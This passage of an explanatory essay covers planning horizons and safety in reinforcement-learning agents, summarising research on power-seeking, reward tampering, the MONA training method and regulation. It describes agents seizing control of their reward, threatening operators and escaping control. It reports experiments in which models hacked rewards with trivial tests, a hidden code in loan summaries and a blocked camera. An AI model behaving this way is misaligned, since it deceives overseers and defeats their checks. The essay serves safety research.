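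A discount has no such cut-off. The condition becomes $g\gamma^d/(1-\gamma) > c$, which a large enough gain satisfies for any $\gamma$ above 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, gains that start 50 cycles from now are worth at most about 0.05, but the agent would still give up 0.04 of immediate reward for the largest of these gains.

To limit what an agent will try to do, the horizon also has to end at a fixed cycle. With a moving window, the agent in harvest-or-invest kept building up its stock even though it never looked more than three cycles ahead.

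### Keeping options open

Money and influence help with many different goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) therefore examines which actions are best for most reward functions, without assuming a particular goal. Suppose an agent has to enter one of two corridors. The left corridor leads to one room and the right corridor to three, and the agent stays forever in the room it chooses. Each corridor and each room has its own reward per cycle, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the agent knows all the rewards.

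If $\gamma$ is close to 0, only the corridors' own rewards matter, and the agent goes right in half of all cases. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, only the rooms matter, and the agent goes right in 75% of cases because three of the four rooms are behind the right corridor. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the corridor and the room have equal weight, and the agent goes right in 67.5% of cases.

The paper proves that, under conditions this example meets, keeping options open tends to be optimal for every discount factor from 0 to 1. The result allows ties, such as the one at 0. A heavier discount can therefore weaken the tendency, as it does here, but it doesn't reverse it.

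A heavy discount doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that, for any reward function, if the discount factor changes from one value between 0 and 1 to another, there is a new reward function that keeps the best policies exactly the same. In the corridor example, a designer could give the agent a reward on entering a corridor equal to the value of the rooms behind it, so that an agent that hardly cares about later cycles would choose as if it cared about them.

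### A theorem for finite episodes

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, design an idealised agent, related to AIXI, that acts in an endless series of episodes, each $m$ cycles long. It chooses its actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. It runs on an isolated computer, and the operator who gives it rewards has no contact with the outside world until the episode is over. If the operator ends the episode early, the agent receives a reward of 0 in each remaining cycle.

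Anything the agent causes in the outside world therefore happens after it has received all the rewards it cares about, so the delay in the condition above is always longer than the remaining horizon. The agent may still try to influence the operator, but it has nothing to gain from power outside the room.

This is true of the real situation, but the agent acts on what it believes. Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changes this number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief predicts every past reward just as well as the correct belief does.

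Their solution is a prior that penalises memory use. Each candidate model of the world gets a weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\ell$ is the amount of memory it needs to predict events during an episode and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. A model in which the outside world changes during the episode and affects the reward needs memory for that world as well as for the room. If this takes 20 extra memory cells and $\beta = 0.5$, the model's weight falls by a factor of about a million. The agent plans with its single most probable model rather than a mixture, so an unlikely model has no influence on what it does.

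The safety theorem concerns "benign" models, in which an episode's rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent caused during that episode. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The main assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model. To support this assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked at the better programs on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning and found that those for larger environments used more memory. They present this as a proof of concept, and it is only indirect evidence about models of the whole world.

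The agent also has to become competent, so a human mentor takes over for whole episodes, more often when the agent expects to learn more from watching. If the agent's candidate models include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, the mentor takes over less and less often, and the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

All of this holds as the number of episodes goes to infinity. For earlier episodes, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect the agent to learn early that ending the episode stops its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. A harsher memory penalty could slow the agent's learning, because it also lowers the prior weight of the true model.

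The agent has no reason to be honest, because it earns reward for solutions that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure harmless enough for people to correct by trial and error. They take more seriously the possibility that the agent would threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless it gets a high reward. They argue that it can act there only through the operator, who could prevent it from carrying out the threat by doing nothing once the episode ends. This assumes that the operator recognises which actions would carry out the threat. In any case, nobody could run the agent, because it has to consider a vast number of models of the entire world.

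### Taking over the reward within an episode

The isolated agent is safe partly because it can do so little before the episode ends. An agent with more freedom might gain control of its reward early enough to benefit. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) explains why it might want to. Suppose people send a large reward whenever something about the world satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what that is. It may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfies them. In the agent's ordinary experience, the satisfying state of the world and the reward always occur together, so both explanations give the same probability to every percept and Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights.

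The agent can still test the first explanation by interfering with the signal, and we can work out how long a horizon makes the test worthwhile. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.5 per cycle. Gaining control of the signal takes one cycle, in which the agent earns nothing. If only the signal matters, it then earns 1 in every later cycle. If the task itself matters, it earns 0 in the next cycle, realises its mistake and goes back to work. Let $p$ be its probability that only the signal matters. With $n \geq 2$ cycles left, interfering is worth

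$$p(n-1) + (1-p) \cdot 0.5(n-2) = 0.5(1+p)\,n - 1,$$

which is more than the $0.5n$ from ordinary work if $n > 2/p$. An agent with $p = 0.5$ needs only five cycles, while one with $p = 0.1$ needs 21. Episodes of ten cycles would therefore deter the second agent but not the first. If control takes effect in the same cycle, as with the delusion box, one cycle can be enough.

The calculation assumes that the agent can gain control and that nobody stops it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument needs similar assumptions. One, according to Towards AI's summary *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent in any game it is possible to win. Another, according to the same summary, fails for simple systems with a restricted set of actions, which is why the argument does not apply to the isolated agent.

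The 2022 paper goes further, concluding that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, according to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*. A short horizon should make more difference here. Suppose the agent already controls its reward, receives a reward of 1 per cycle, and could use more resources to reduce its risk of losing control by one in a thousand. With ten cycles left, this is worth at most 0.01, but with a million cycles left it may be worth up to 1,000. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss several remedies, including short-sightedness ("myopia"), but have concerns about each one.

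A different kind of objection is that trained systems may not pursue reward at all. *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview from Hear This Idea, discusses this objection and whether evolution is a good analogy for reinforcement learning. If the objection is right, the argument about seizing rewards doesn't apply directly to trained systems. Neither does the argument for short horizons, because a system that doesn't pursue reward may still care about the future after its rewards stop.

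### Training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested short horizons in training. Their concern is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. They focus on hacks that need at least two steps, neither of which is enough alone. In their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, training adjusts each action only to its immediate score:

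$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_k + A_k \mid h_{k-1} a_k\,].$$

The approval $A_k$ is a supervisor's judgement of how much the action will help later on. The supervisor must judge this without seeing what the action leads to.

In harvest-or-invest with three cycles left and a stock of 1, a supervisor who knows the game would give these scores:

| Action | Reward now | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
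| Harvest | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Invest | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

An agent with a horizon of one cycle then invests, as the best three-cycle plan requires. If the supervisor wrongly believes that investments succeed only 40% of the time, the approval for investing falls to 2.8 and the agent harvests instead. The supervisor's judgment therefore limits how well the agent can plan. Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect approval makes the agent optimal, and that approval based on how an expert would continue makes the agent at least as good as the expert.

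They also prove that the agent has no incentive to control states or rewards after the current step. It does have an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making a bad action look promising.

In Farquhar and colleagues' first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests and for passing them, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. The researchers told the model to be a "bad programmer" so that it had something left to learn. They trained it on 649 problems and held back 500 for evaluation.

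After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to make its tests trivial. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. The MONA model earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both models had tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

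In the second experiment, the model first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. A second model penalised any reference to nationality. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

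The MONA model scored about 0.4 and the ordinary one scored higher, although the penalties for both were below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary model had hidden the nationality in its tone by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

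This evidence that the hack needed two steps is less clear early in training. When the researchers gave the ordinary model's summaries to a separate, unchanged model, it could at first exploit them nearly as well as the ordinary model could. The ordinary model later developed a code that it could read better than the unchanged model could.

The third experiment tested longer horizons on a small grid. An agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step, in episodes of up to 50 steps. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to deliver only one. It could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The extra steps reduced its reward by at most 0.5, less than the 1 it earned for the second box, so any agent that looked far enough ahead had a reason to block the camera.

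With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent delivered one box as intended. The agent blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera. If blocking the camera required more boxes, the horizon could safely be longer. A designer who doesn't know what hacks are possible can't calculate the range of safe horizons.

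The researchers also report a failed experiment. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at low prices. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several ways of colluding but settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The experiment therefore could not show whether MONA prevents collusion.

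MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its supervisor can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which top players thought was a blunder until it turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have found it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems, because people can still detect and correct most reward hacking.

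It also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The designer therefore has to choose steps small enough to judge, and for a very capable system they might have to be very short.

### How the long term comes back

The results depend on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the supervisor's judgement with an experiment. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let it make the loan decision, and used the outcome as approval. The trained model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the copy to the profitable decision. Its horizon was still one step, but the approval now reflected the consequences of that step.

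Approval that relies on a more powerful forecaster has the same weakness. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, without telling the supervisor why. In the extreme case, the supervisor lets the agent act to the end and uses the total reward as approval, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Changing the approval can therefore produce anything from cautious to fully far-sighted behaviour, even if the horizon stays at one step. A safety argument based on the horizon must also cover the source of the rewards.

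Even without such approval, a short horizon in training doesn't determine what the trained system pursues. It determines which behaviour training reinforces, but many aims can produce that behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models learn to write coherent paragraphs even though their initial training rewards only predicting the next word. They also warn that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it may attempt long hacks that its training never encouraged. They cite Richard Ngo, an earlier critic of short-sighted training, who worried that a system might learn to optimise for something on its own while it runs.

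Extending the horizon by a step doesn't always make an agent's behaviour more effective either. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose the path with the best total, 91, while one that looks two steps ahead chooses the other path and ends with −91. By the same kind of accident, an agent with a short horizon could take the first step of a long hack because that step brings immediate reward, and then find the rest within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues therefore can't prove that short horizons rule out long hacks, though they think finding one by accident is much less dangerous than searching for it.

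### Regulating by planning horizon

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that any agent that plans over a long period, whether or not it was trained by reinforcement learning, has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. They doubt that tests would reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent, so they propose that governments ban developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them, with mandatory reporting.

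A regulator would have to decide what counts as long-term planning. The agent trained with MONA has a horizon of one step, but with good approval it can carry out a plan of many steps. A rule about behaviour might therefore forbid an agent that a rule about training objectives would permit. *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) instead proposes to regulate agents by the sequences of actions they take on their own. An inspector can observe these sequences more easily than a system's aims. But a short sequence can still do harm, and some of its consequences may appear only long after it ends.
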